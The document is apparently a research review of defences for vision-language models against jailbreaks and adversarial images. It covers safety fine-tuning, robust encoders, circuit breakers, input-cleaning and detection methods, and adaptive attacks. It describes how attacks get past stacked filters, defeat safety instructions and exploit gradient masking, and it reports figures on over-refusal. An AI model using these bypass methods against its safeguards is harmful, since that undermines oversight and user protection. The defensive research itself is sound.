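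An attacker who has the weights of every filter can optimise one image against all of them together, so giving the filters different encoders is not enough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image could jailbreak eight open models at once in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one. Their experiment did not include guard models, but the result is a reason not to estimate a combined miss rate by multiplying rates measured one filter at a time. *Multi-Faceted Attack*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, found that attacks can get past several stacked safeguards on leading vision-language models.

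Filters that rely on different evidence are more likely to fail independently. An image can affect a text-only output check only through the words that the main model writes. A detector of perturbed images checks for signs of tampering instead of harmful content. Combining such checks should help more than adding a second guard with the same encoder, although an attacker who knows about all of them can still target them with one image.

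## Trials of safety training and robust encoders

Filters leave the main model unchanged, so any attack that gets past them can exploit the same weaknesses. Researchers have also tried to remove those weaknesses with further training. One approach teaches the model to refuse harmful combinations of image and text. Another retrains only the vision encoder, so that a perturbed image produces nearly the same vectors as the original.

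### Teaching a model to refuse HADES

After designing HADES, Li and colleagues tried the first approach on LLaVA-1.5, using 2,286 training examples of two kinds. In the first kind, the image showed a harmful word and the text referred to it, as in the hiding stage of the attack. The model learned to name the word and then refuse. Each of these examples was paired with another that had the same image but a harmless instruction, which the model learned to follow. In the second kind, the text always asked for a description, and the model learned to describe ordinary pictures and decline to describe harmful ones.

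In the first kind, both examples use the same image, so the decision to refuse has to depend on the request. In the second kind, the decision depends on the picture alone. This rule is cruder because it could also stop a content moderator from getting a description of a violent picture.

The researchers used LoRA to train the model on examples from the first half of the HADES data and tested it on the second half. For attacks that combined the typographic word with the harmful picture, the success rate fell from 79.20% to 6.67%. For attacks that also included the gradient image, it fell from 89.53% to 5.07%. The score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general ability with images, fell from 63.40 to 57.90, a loss of about 9%, though Li and colleagues do not consider it significant.

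The training and test images came from the same generator and had the same layout, so the model may have learned to recognise HADES rather than harmful requests in general. The harmless examples paired with the harmful ones should have discouraged this. But the researchers tested only harmful requests, so they could not tell how often the model refused harmless requests about similar images.

The result with the gradient image is even weaker evidence. The paper does not say that the researchers computed a new image for the retrained model. If they reused the old one, it had to transfer to a model with different weights, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such images lose much of their effect as a model trains further. The retrained model gave slightly fewer harmful answers with the gradient image than without it, which suggests that the image no longer helped the attack.

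### Larger and more general safety datasets

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), Zong, Bohdal and colleagues sought a remedy that did not depend on one attack. They first asked whether bad training data had made the models unsafe. An early version of Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe, and the researchers retrained the model without them. On one set of harmful text requests, the original language model answered 9.5%, LLaVA-1.5 26.5% and the retrained version 22.5%, so the flagged examples explained only a small part of the increase.

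This experiment also complicates the claim by Li and colleagues that adjusting more weights does more damage. The LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 31.0% of the same requests, more than the fully trained version. The difference almost disappeared once both had trained on the cleaned data.

Zong and colleagues then built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images, 977 of them harmful. Each harmless image came with one harmless and one harmful instruction, and each harmful image came with an instruction and an explanation of why the image was harmful. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on these examples together with 5,000 ordinary ones, which took less than an hour on two data-centre GPUs. For comparison, they trained another copy on an existing text-only safety dataset. The table shows the percentage of requests the model did not refuse.

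| Test | Original model | Text-only safety data | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text with an added line that urges compliance | 78.27 | 8.90 | 13.08 |
| Harmful instruction about a harmless image | 87.46 | 85.13 | 0.90 |
| Harmful image | 72.62 | 56.57 | 0.23 |
| FigStep | 90.40 | 87.00 | 0.00 |

Text-only training made the model much safer on text but hardly changed its answers to FigStep. This is direct evidence that refusals learned from text may not carry over to images, even after recent safety training.

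The FigStep result is also better evidence of general learning than the HADES trial. VLGuard's images came from collections of memes, advertisements, private photographs and dangerous objects, so the model had learned to refuse FigStep attacks without training on them. In another test, the researchers left every example about privacy out of the training data, and the model still refused all the harmful images on that topic.

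The main drawback was excessive caution. LLaVA-1.5 originally answered 91.2% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but only 41.6% after training on VLGuard alone. Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples brought this back to 80.8%, and text-only examples restored answers about as well as examples with images. The test questions had no images, however. Zhang, Feng and colleagues later found that a blank image made one released VLGuard version of LLaVA-1.5 stricter and another looser, so refusals still depended on the image after safety training.

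*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger dataset of 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The model learns to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one instead of copying a single correct answer. Twelve models wrote the answers, and GPT-4V chose between them based on harmlessness and helpfulness. A safety classifier still labelled 11.7% of the preferred answers unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

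On MM-SafetyBench, one training method cut LLaVA-1.5's average rate of unsafe answers from 20.54% to 0.60%, and another cut it to 0.45%. The percentages imply a fall from 138 unsafe answers out of 672 to three or four. The starting rate is surprisingly low. On images that combined pictures and words it was 17.26%, while Zou, Kang and colleagues measured 70.5% on such images with the same model. The two teams must have used very different prompts, questions or standards, so the results of their defences are not comparable.

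The unsafe rate depended heavily on the amount of data. It fell only to 18.75% with 1,000 examples, but reached 2.53% with 10,000 and 0.60% with 30,000. It then rose slightly to 1.49% with 90,000, a difference of six answers. VLGuard changed a model's behaviour with far fewer examples, perhaps because its examples include explicit refusals.

The range of answers in the training data also affected safety. A copy trained on 10,000 examples whose answers all came from the safest models still complied with 65.4% of harmful text requests that ended with a line urging compliance. The rate was 6.5% for a copy trained on answers from all twelve models. The model seems to need examples of bad answers to learn what to avoid, much as the HADES defence relied on pairs of harmful and harmless examples.

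More recent results from Lee, Shu and Xiong, who used only 1,400 targeted examples, suggest that choosing training examples carefully can partly make up for having fewer of them. The examples still need to cover different tasks, because a model that learns to refuse in one task does not automatically refuse in others, such as locating things in an image. Yang and colleagues object that no dataset can cover every harmful image, and that safety training is costly and makes models refuse too often. Combining their gap-narrowing method with existing defences improved some of those defences by up to 18.2%, so the method may work better as an addition to safety training than as a replacement for it.

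None of this training targets gradient attacks directly. The main tests of SPA-VL include no images computed from gradients. Zong and colleagues tested their VLGuard models against the attack by Qi and colleagues. The attack made the models more harmful, but they remained safer than the original models under the same attack.

### Training an encoder against perturbations

Adversarial training addresses perturbations directly, by including an attack in every training step. For an encoder φ and training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the objective is

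min over φ of Σᵢ [ max over z of L(φ, z, yᵢ) ], where |z − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel

L measures the encoder's error, and z is any version of the image within the perturbation budget ε. Projected gradient descent handles the inner part by finding an altered image on which the error is large. The developer then handles the outer part by adjusting the encoder's weights to reduce the error on that image. Both steps repeat with new images, each altered to attack the updated encoder.

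An earlier method, TeCoA, applied this to CLIP, the encoder used in LLaVA. CLIP can classify an image by using its companion text network to find the class name whose vector points in the direction most similar to the image's. TeCoA used the classification errors on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, as L.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with this. Training on a fixed list of class names can distort how the encoder represents everything else. The method also considers only a vector's direction, not its length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so they count as identical for classification, but LLaVA's connector would receive numbers twice as large as those it had learned to interpret.

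Their method, FARE, uses the original encoder's output as the target:

L(φ, x) = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², where |z − x| ≤ ε at every pixel

φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the copy being trained. The loss is small only if φ maps every permitted version of an image to nearly the same vector that φ₀ gives for the clean image. The training requires no labels. Since the clean image is one of the permitted versions, φ also has to reproduce the original encoder's output on clean images. A developer can therefore put φ into a finished vision-language model without retraining the connector or the language model.

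Schlarmann and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the change can affect classification. If the original vector has length r and the new one lies a distance d away, the cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/r. With r = 10 and d = 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.1. This limit covers only the effect of replacing the encoder, so an attacker may still be able to find a damaging perturbation.

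Training took two passes through ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP. The researchers then replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with the newly trained one and attacked the complete model. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on VQAv2, a test that asks questions about photographs.

| Encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
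| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

Even with the two most robust encoders here, the attack at 4/255 removed about half of the model's accuracy. TeCoA was very slightly more robust than FARE on this test, but it lost almost twice as much accuracy on clean images. FARE did better on average across this and three other tests, both with and without an attack.

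Some abilities declined more than others. On questions that require reading text in images, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lowered accuracy on clean images by about a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.6%. On ScienceQA, accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 62.3%. The model also made more mistakes about which objects were present in a picture.

FARE gave much stronger protection against attackers who wanted a particular answer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5 produce one of six chosen texts, using 25 images for each. With the original encoder they succeeded every time, even at 2/255. With FARE trained at 4/255 they never succeeded at either budget. Perturbations could therefore still shift the vectors enough to spoil an answer, but not enough to dictate it. A much shorter search succeeded only 59.3% of the time on the undefended model at 2/255, so testing a defence with that search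 would have made it seem better than it was.

The FARE encoder also protected LLaVA against adversarial images made on another model, OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder but a different language model. With the original CLIP encoder, these images lowered the standard score for LLaVA's captions from 115.5 to 25.5. With the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same images.

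### Robust encoders and jailbreaks

Schlarmann and colleagues also ran the jailbreak attack by Qi and colleagues, computing new images for each encoder. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests LLaVA-1.5 answered harmfully. The FARE encoder had trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, which all three attacks exceeded.

| Perturbation budget | Original CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 |
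| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

The attack at 16/255 added 12 harmful answers with the original encoder but only two with FARE. At 64/255, it added 24 with the original encoder and 10 with FARE. FARE removed much of the perturbation's effect but prevented none of the harmful answers that the model already gave with a clean image. It was unlikely to prevent those, because its training preserves what the original encoder would have passed to the language model.

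Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, since better attacks could appear. With 40 requests, a difference of one or two answers also means little.

### Newer robust encoders

Later methods mostly try to lose less accuracy on clean images or to make better use of text. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares several of them on nine image classification datasets, using a small version of CLIP and a budget of only 1/255. The table gives average accuracy in percent, calculated from their separate results.

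| Encoder | No attack | Attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.6 | 2.4 |
| TeCoA | 33.9 | 21.1 |
| FARE | 46.6 | 17.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 36.0 | 23.2 |

PMG-AFT, which uses the original CLIP to guide training, scored slightly higher than TeCoA in both columns. It scored about five points higher than FARE under attack but about eleven points lower on clean images. None of the three came close to the original encoder's accuracy on clean images.

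These averages depend heavily on the choice of datasets and training. Schlarmann and colleagues' own test of an encoder of the same size gave FARE 60.5% on clean images and 38.0% at 1/255. They had trained that version specifically for a perturbation budget of 1/255, and their 13 datasets included some easier ones.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) proposes a middle way between TeCoA, which relies on class names, and FARE, which uses no text, by guiding the training with higher-quality text. Fu and Zhang's survey includes a more thorough approach, in which developers train the encoder from scratch on perturbed images, then use perturbed images again when they teach the complete model to follow instructions. Fu and Zhang describe its gains in robustness as substantial but leave it out of their numerical comparison. It is also much more expensive than adjusting an existing encoder, because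 developers have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

### Interrupting harmful answers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces circuit breakers, a method that changes the internal states that occur while a model produces a harmful answer, on the theory that these states are similar whichever attack caused them. Refusal training instead teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests, which can vary endlessly.

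The training uses one set of harmful examples and one of ordinary examples. For a harmful example, let h₀ be the original model's hidden state and h the state of the model in training. The loss is

L_harm = max(0, cos(h, h₀))

The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If h₀ = (1, 0), training might move h from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the loss would fall from 1 to 0. The maximum stops the training from pushing the states further apart than that. For ordinary examples, the loss is the distance between the two states, which keeps the model's normal behaviour in place:

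L_keep = ‖h − h₀‖

When a model trained this way begins a harmful answer, its internal states can no longer produce the rest, so the answer tends to turn into nonsense or stop.

The researchers applied the method to a version of LLaVA-NeXT, leaving its vision encoder and connector unchanged. They tested it on 133 harmful image-text pairs, with and without a perturbation of up to 32/255 computed to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. People judged whether the model complied. The table shows the results in percent, with the last column giving the score on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with images.

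| Model | Complied, no attack | Complied under attack | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4 | 91.0 | 34.7 |
| With a written safety instruction | 12.0 | 96.2 | 33.8 |
| With circuit breakers | 2.3 | 14.3 | 34.2 |

The safety instruction worked well on ordinary harmful images, but under attack the model complied more often with the instruction than without it. Testing only on ordinary images would therefore have made it look like a good defence. Circuit breakers did far better under attack and reduced general ability only slightly, although the perturbation still raised the number of harmful answers from 3 to 19.

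The attack was also poorly suited to this defence. It aimed for an agreeable opening, but circuit breakers are designed to act on the harmful content that follows, so a model can start with "Sure" and still break down before it gives any dangerous information. An attacker who knew about the defence would choose a different objective. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate on the text-only versions of the defended models by modifying an attack on their input vectors.

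Circuit breakers also depend on their training examples. In tests on text, they protected best against the kinds of harm in those examples, and training on broad categories of harm generalised better than training on narrow ones. The training also made the text models refuse ordinary requests somewhat more often. Llama 3, for example, refused 6.2% of them, up from 2.2% before.

### What each remedy protects

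A typographic image or a harmful photograph contains no perturbation for a robust encoder to resist. The encoder passes the image's meaning to the language model, and only the language model can refuse. VLGuard and SPA-VL help it decide when to refuse, and circuit breakers disrupt the answer if it fails to do so.

Safety training offers little protection when an attacker disguises one picture as another. If a perturbation makes a medical scan look healthy to the encoder, the language model receives the vectors of a healthy scan, which contain nothing that should trigger a refusal. Zou and colleagues note that a wrong label is not harmful in itself, so it would not trigger a circuit breaker. A robust encoder can help if the change is small. It offers much less assurance against the gradient image in HADES, whose pixels can take any value.

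Jailbreaks computed from gradients fall between these cases, because they use a perturbation to obtain a harmful answer. Both kinds of training made these jailbreaks less successful, but the results do not show which works better because the tests differed. FARE was tested on images computed for each version of LLaVA-1.5, while circuit breakers were tested against a different attack on a different model, with requests that were much more harmful.

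FARE changes only the encoder and circuit breakers change only the language model, so a developer could combine them, but none of these trials did. The two might interfere with each other, because FARE made LLaVA-1.5 worse at reading text in images, and a model that misreads a harmful word may fail to refuse the request.

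## Trials of defences that act on each input

Some defences act on each request without changing the model's weights, unlike safety training and robust encoders, which change the model before anyone uses it. These defences clean the image, compare several answers, or change how the model processes its input. Qi and colleagues point out that they protect only models that the developer runs, because an attacker with their own copy of the model can leave the defence out.

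### Cleaning the image

DiffPure, the cleaning process that Qi and colleagues tried against their own attack, covers the perturbation with random noise and then removes the noise. The removal relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures back into clean ones. For an image x₀, the noisy version is

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · η

Here η is random noise, and αₜ sets how much of the image remains. Qi and colleagues tried three noise levels, with image and noise weights of 0.97 and 0.25 at the lightest, 0.87 and 0.5 at the middle, and 0.66 and 0.75 at the heaviest. The diffusion model then generates a clean picture that fits what is left. The outline of a panda survives, but a perturbation depends on the exact values of thousands of pixels, which the diffusion model is unlikely to restore.

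The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs when Qi and colleagues repeated their sentence-completion test on MiniGPT-4 with cleaned images. With an ordinary picture, the rate was 34.8%.

| Perturbation budget | No cleaning | Light noise | Middle noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
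| No budget | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

If the method adds too little noise, part of the perturbation remains, and the diffusion model may keep it as a detail of the picture. If it adds too much, the diffusion model has to generate much of the picture from scratch, which may then no longer show what the user sent. This test could not detect that kind of damage, because a model can complete a sentence without using the picture.

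However, light noise hardly helped at a budget of 16/255 yet worked best at 64/255, and Qi and colleagues do not explain why. Each row appears to rest on a single adversarial image, so the differences may reflect the individual images more than the budget.

The overall rate also understates the benefit of cleaning. The attack had most increased outputs that attacked people for their identity. At 16/255, these fell from 8.4% to 4.0% with light noise and to 2.7% at the middle level, the same rate as with an ordinary picture. Cleaning can therefore remove most of the toxicity that the attack added, but not what the model produces without an attack.

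Cleaning cannot stop a harmful request written legibly in the image, because a good cleaning method preserves what a person can see, including large, high-contrast letters. Noise heavy enough to make those letters unreadable would also obscure the text in photographs of street signs, receipts and homework.

### Comparing several answers

*JailGuard* (2023) detects attacks by their fragility. It makes eight altered copies of the input and has the model answer each one. For images, the alterations include rotating, blurring and reducing the number of colours. The answers to a harmless input should stay much the same, but the answers to an attack may differ because it can work on some copies and fail on others.

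To measure disagreement, the method turns each answer into a vector and calculates its cosine similarity to every answer, including itself. It divides each answer's similarities by their sum, which gives a distribution Qᵢ, and compares the distributions in pairs:

D(i, j) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) × log(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k))

If any D exceeds 0.025, the method flags the image as an attack. Suppose two of three answers are identical. If the third has a similarity of 0.9 to the others, the distributions are (0.34, 0.34, 0.31) and (0.32, 0.32, 0.36), and D is about 0.005. If its similarity is only 0.2, the distributions are (0.45, 0.45, 0.09) and (0.14, 0.14, 0.71), and D is about 0.87. The method also flags an input if all eight answers are refusals, since refusals would agree with one another.

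The image tests for *JailGuard* used MiniGPT-4, with 200 gradient-made jailbreak images, 200 typographic ones and 600 harmless inputs. The researchers chose the mix of alterations and the threshold using 70% of this data and then tested on all of it, which favours their method. A later test by another team, in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026), is a better guide. JailGuard caught 86.0% of attacks on LLaVA-1.6 but also flagged 35.3% of harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL, it caught 64.1% of attacks and flagged 51.9% of harmless inputs, little better than guessing.

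Hua and colleagues give several reasons for the poor result on Qwen. Some attacks worked on nearly every copy, so the harmful answers agreed. Qwen refused other attacks most of the time, so its answers again looked consistent and the attacks went undetected, though this was not really a failure of safety. The false alarms came partly from rotation, which can change the right answer to a question about a photograph.

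Two newer defences of this type also aim to recover the correct answer. Their tests covered attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture or answer harmless questions wrongly, but did not include jailbreaks.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) is designed to avoid generating many answers for every image. It first makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, masking, blurring and compressing it, and runs only the vision encoder on them. If the encoder's output stays similar enough, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the model describes the original and all ten copies, and *VALD* applies the *JailGuard* comparison to the descriptions. If the descriptions still disagree, a larger language model, which does not see the image, writes a single description from the details that most of them share.

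Across three models and three attacks, the method detected between 91.2% and 99.9% of altered images and flagged between 4% and 7% of clean ones. A false alarm does less harm here than with *JailGuard*, because the user gets a slower answer instead of a refusal. Kadvil and colleagues scored each description by its similarity to one written by a person. On LLaVA-1.5, one attack lowered the score from 0.722 to 0.268, and the defence raised it to 0.716. The robust encoder FARE scored 0.570 against the same attack and 0.672 on clean images.

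The method's effectiveness depends on which alterations it uses. Li, Zhao and colleagues' attack on commercial models crops the image while computing the perturbation. When Kadvil and colleagues limited their method to cropping, it barely changed the score against this attack, which was 0.360 without the defence and 0.359 with it. Blurring alone raised the score to 0.707, and the full mixture of alterations raised it to 0.673. The method can also fail when most copies lead to the same mistake. For one noisy picture of two motorcycles, the descriptions of most copies included a third motorcycle, and so did the final answer.

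*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) varies the question instead of the image. A language model rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. For example, a question about whether the main item in a picture is a T-shirt or jeans might become separate questions about the item's position and type. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions, the language model combines them into one answer per version, and a vote among the five answers decides the final one. Because the image stays the same, the defence works only to the extent that the perturbation's effect depends on the question.

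A full-access attack at 2/255 lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about photographs from 86.2% to 44.5%, and the question defence raised it to 75.4%. With the defence, accuracy on clean images was 87.1%. JPEG compression alone, which needs no extra answers from the model, raised accuracy under attack to 68%. Combining the question defence with random changes to the image raised it to 80%, so the two approaches seem to correct partly different errors.

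Asking more questions also raised accuracy on clean images, from 62.5% to 75.8% on ImageNet-D, a test of object recognition, so only part of the gain comes from undoing the attack. The defence helped much less against AttackVLM, which tries to make the image resemble a different one. Accuracy on photograph questions rose only from 75% to 79%. A small gain would be expected if the vision encoder represents the wrong picture, because the model then answers every version of the question from the same false evidence. However, AttackVLM was also a weaker attack, so there was less accuracy to recover.

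### Turning the image back into text

Models refuse harmful requests more often when they come as text than as images, so another defence is to replace the image with words. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents one version, called ECSO. The model first answers as usual and then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it judges the answer safe, the user receives it. If not, the model captions the image with the user's question in mind, then answers the question again from the caption alone, with an added instruction to be harmless and ethical.

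Captioning the image reverses the hiding stage of HADES. If the image shows a harmful phrase, the caption usually copies it, so the language model receives the phrase as text.

Gou and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on eight MM-SafetyBench topics, using pictures that included harmful words. They left out the other five topics because even language models without images did poorly on them. With the defence, the share of harmful answers fell from 51.2% to 13.6%, according to the results for each topic. The paper prints a higher starting average, which does not match those results.

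The method also requires the model to identify its own harmful answers. LLaVA-1.5 classified more than 95% of 1,000 answers correctly, with or without the image. Between 0% and 4.6% of ordinary questions triggered false alarms, depending on the model and the test. These had little effect on performance because the model still answered from the caption. LLaVA-1.5 scored 30.5 on MM-Vet without the defence and 30.6 with it.

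On VLSafe, which pairs harmful text with harmless photographs, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from about 20% to 91.8%. When Gou and colleagues kept the image alongside the caption, the share was still 85.6%, so the self-check, the caption and the added instruction account for most of the improvement on this test. These results only partly support their argument that removing the image is the key to the method. Removing it mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture.

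### Adding a protective perturbation

A defence can also add a warning to each image. In *Attack as Defense*, Li, Wang and Fang (2025) use the same mathematics as Shayegani and colleagues' attack on the vision encoder, but to protect the model. They compute a patch whose representation resembles that of a sign warning about harmful content, make it partly transparent and lay it over a quarter of every image the model receives. They also give the model a written instruction to refuse dangerous questions if the image contains such a warning.

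The patch has almost no effect alone. On a small subset of MM-SafetyBench, attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 75.0% of the time without a defence and 74.4% with only the patch. The instruction alone lowered the rate to 51.2%, and the two together to 38.7%. On the eight most harmful topics of the full test, with pictures and words combined, the rate fell from 56.7% to 30.7% with the instruction and to 12.6% with both. With ECSO, the rate in the same test was 21.5%, a somewhat worse result than in Gou and colleagues' own test.

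The patch added less protection against perturbed images, which succeeded 89.0% of the time without a defence, 53.5% with the instruction and 47.5% with both. Some of the drop from 53.5% to 47.5% may come from the patch covering part of the picture. Li, Wang and Fang argue against this because the patch is transparent and the model sometimes repeats the patch's warning, but testing a plain patch of the same size would have been a better check.

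The instruction's effect also varies widely between models. On ShareGPT4V, the instruction alone lowered the success rate from 52.2% to 0.8%. On LLaVA-1.6, the rate was still 44.6% with the instruction alone, and adding the patch lowered it to 18.0%. A safety instruction can fail badly against a perturbation computed to defeat it, as the trial of circuit breakers showed. This trial was an easier test of the instruction because the images were perturbed to attack only the vision encoder.

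### Reading and changing the model's internal states

Hua and colleagues avoid extra answers by reading the model's hidden state just before it starts to write. They take the state of the last input token at a middle layer, and a small network reduces it from about 4,000 numbers to 256. They then compare the result z with stored examples of harmless and harmful inputs:

score = ‖z − b₅₀‖ − ‖z − m₅₀‖

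Here b₅₀ is the 50th closest harmless example and m₅₀ is the 50th closest harmful one. An input at distance 0.9 from b₅₀ and 0.4 from m₅₀ scores 0.5, which suggests an attack.

The harmful examples are meant to reduce false alarms. An earlier detector, JailDAM, learned only from harmless inputs and flagged whatever looked unfamiliar. When Hua and colleagues added new kinds of harmless material to the test, such as questions about medical scans, the share of JailDAM's warnings that were correct fell from 94.9% to 56.9%.

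At the best layer, the researchers' own method caught 94.1% of jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6 and flagged 10.1% of harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL the figures were 96.1% and 17.8%. The test included a type of attack absent from the training data. The false-alarm rate varied considerably between training runs. The method adds about 4% to the model's input-processing time and can block a request before the model writes anything. It missed attacks spread over several turns of conversation until the researchers added five to ten examples of them.

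Other methods change the model's internal states. *Steering Away from Harm* (2024) presents ASTRA, a method that estimates which parts of an adversarial image cause a harmful answer and uses them to compute a direction in the model's hidden states. ASTRA then removes that direction when the model processes new requests, adjusting the strength to the input. This is similar to removing the shift that an image causes, except that the direction comes from adversarial images.

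Dynamic token reweighting, Jiang and colleagues' method, reduces the influence of particular parts of the image. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, and later tokens use them through attention. The method gives each image token's stored results a weight between 0 and 1. To choose the weights, it first computes a refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts. For each new request, it then takes four optimisation steps to find weights that bring the hidden state closer to refusal. It needs neither a caption nor a safety dataset of images.

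Reweighting lowered the success rate of the full HADES attack, which includes the gradient image, from 23.1% to 3.5% on InternVL-2.5-26B, but only from 11.2% to 8.4% on Llama 4 Scout. Against a version of the attack without the typographic words, it lowered the rate on Llama 4 Scout from 9.3% to 0.8%. This suggests that, at least on Llama 4 Scout, reweighting was less effective against readable words than against the other parts of the attack.

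The benefit of reweighting depends on how success is measured. When VLGuard's harmful instructions were paired with harmless pictures, a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2 gave no recognisable refusal 66.5% of the time, and reweighting cut this to 7.4%. But a language model used as a judge classified only 4.7% of the answers as harmful before reweighting and 3.1% after. Most of the added refusals therefore replaced answers that the judge had classified as harmless.

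The defence lowered LLaVA-1.5's perception score on MME, a broad test of image understanding, only slightly, from 1,474 to 1,449. Giving every image token the same reduced weight did more damage. At a weight of 0.1, the model described a man and a dog in a burning building as an industrial scene with a torch. At 0.5, it only added a fire extinguisher, which the researchers marked as invented. The description with dynamic weights included the same extinguisher, but they marked it as accurate.

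### Safety, ability and delay

The table gives one main result for each defence that has comparable figures from before and after it was applied. The first two rows cover attacks that cause mistakes, where a higher score is better, and the others cover jailbreaks, where a lower rate is better.

| Defence | Measure | Without | With | Ordinary ability, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALD | Similarity to the correct description | 0.268 | 0.716 | Same measure, clean images: 0.722, 0.723 |
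| PDA | Accuracy under attack | 44.5% | 75.4% | Same measure, clean images: 86.2%, 87.1% |
| ECSO | Harmful answers, MM-SafetyBench | 51.2% | 13.6% | MM-Vet: 30.5, 30.6 |
| Protective patch with instruction | Harmful answers, MM-SafetyBench | 56.7% | 12.6% | MM-Vet: 31.1, 23.9 |
| Token reweighting | Harmful answers, HADES | 23.1% | 3.5% | MME perception: 1,474, 1,449 |

The reweighting row combines two models, InternVL for safety and LLaVA-1.5 for ability. The other rows are for LLaVA-1.5.

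The protective patch and ECSO gave similar safety on MM-SafetyBench, but the patch reduced the MM-Vet score by almost a quarter. The patch covers part of every image, including harmless ones, whereas ECSO replaces an image only after the model has classified its own answer as harmful. Li, Wang and Fang describe the loss as manageable, which may be true for casual conversation about photographs but is hardly true for reading charts or medical scans.

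ECSO took 17.8 seconds per request in tests by Li, Wang and Fang, compared with 3.0 seconds for their own method. The requests came from MM-SafetyBench, and many of them trigger ECSO's caption and second answer, so the delay on ordinary requests should be much shorter. The full version of PDA does not skip steps on ordinary requests, and it raised the time per question from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. Its fastest variant took 5.5 seconds but was less accurate on photograph questions in most tests.

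VALD's delay depends on how many images look suspicious. Describing an image took 1.8 seconds without the defence, 1.9 if the image passed the first check and 22.9 if it went through every stage. If 5% of clean images go through every stage, the average is about 3 seconds. If attacks also make up a tenth of all images, the average rises to about 5 seconds. Someone could therefore slow a service down by sending it many altered images, even if none of them misled the model.

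## Tests against informed attackers, and formal guarantees

Many of the reported results for defences come from attack images made before the defence existed. The correction by Wei and colleagues, for example, worked well against the HADES gradient images, but those images were computed for LLaVA-1.5 without the correction. An attacker who knew about the correction could compute new images for the corrected model. This would be an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

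Testing a defence on a fixed set of images gives an average success rate, but an attacker needs only one image that works. If a defence stops 990 of 1,000 attack images, the attack success rate is 1%, but anyone who can try all 1,000 will find the ten that work and can reuse them. Attackers can also learn from failures. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that text prompts in a fixed set never change in response to the defence, while an attacker who reads each reply and revises the next attempt can find out where the defence fails.

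### How a defence can hide gradients

Some defences stop gradient attacks without making the model more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the model receives the image. Values of 103 and 104 both become 100, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. But with a budget of 8/255, the attacker can still raise the value from 103 to 111, which the defence rounds to 110. The model's input then changes by 10, although the attacker changed the picture by only 8.

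This effect is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found it in seven of nine image-classifier defences accepted at a leading conference that year. The paper describes three causes. Operations such as rounding can make the gradient zero or wrong, random changes to the image can make it vary between runs, and a long series of repeated computations can make it vanish or grow too large to use. Some systems that process images for vision-language models have the same features. Chameleon's lookup acts like rounding, and diffusion cleaning combines random noise with a long computation.

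Athalye and colleagues then adapted their attacks to each of the seven defences. Six of the defended classifiers got between 0% and 9% of images right under attack, and the seventh got 55%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255.

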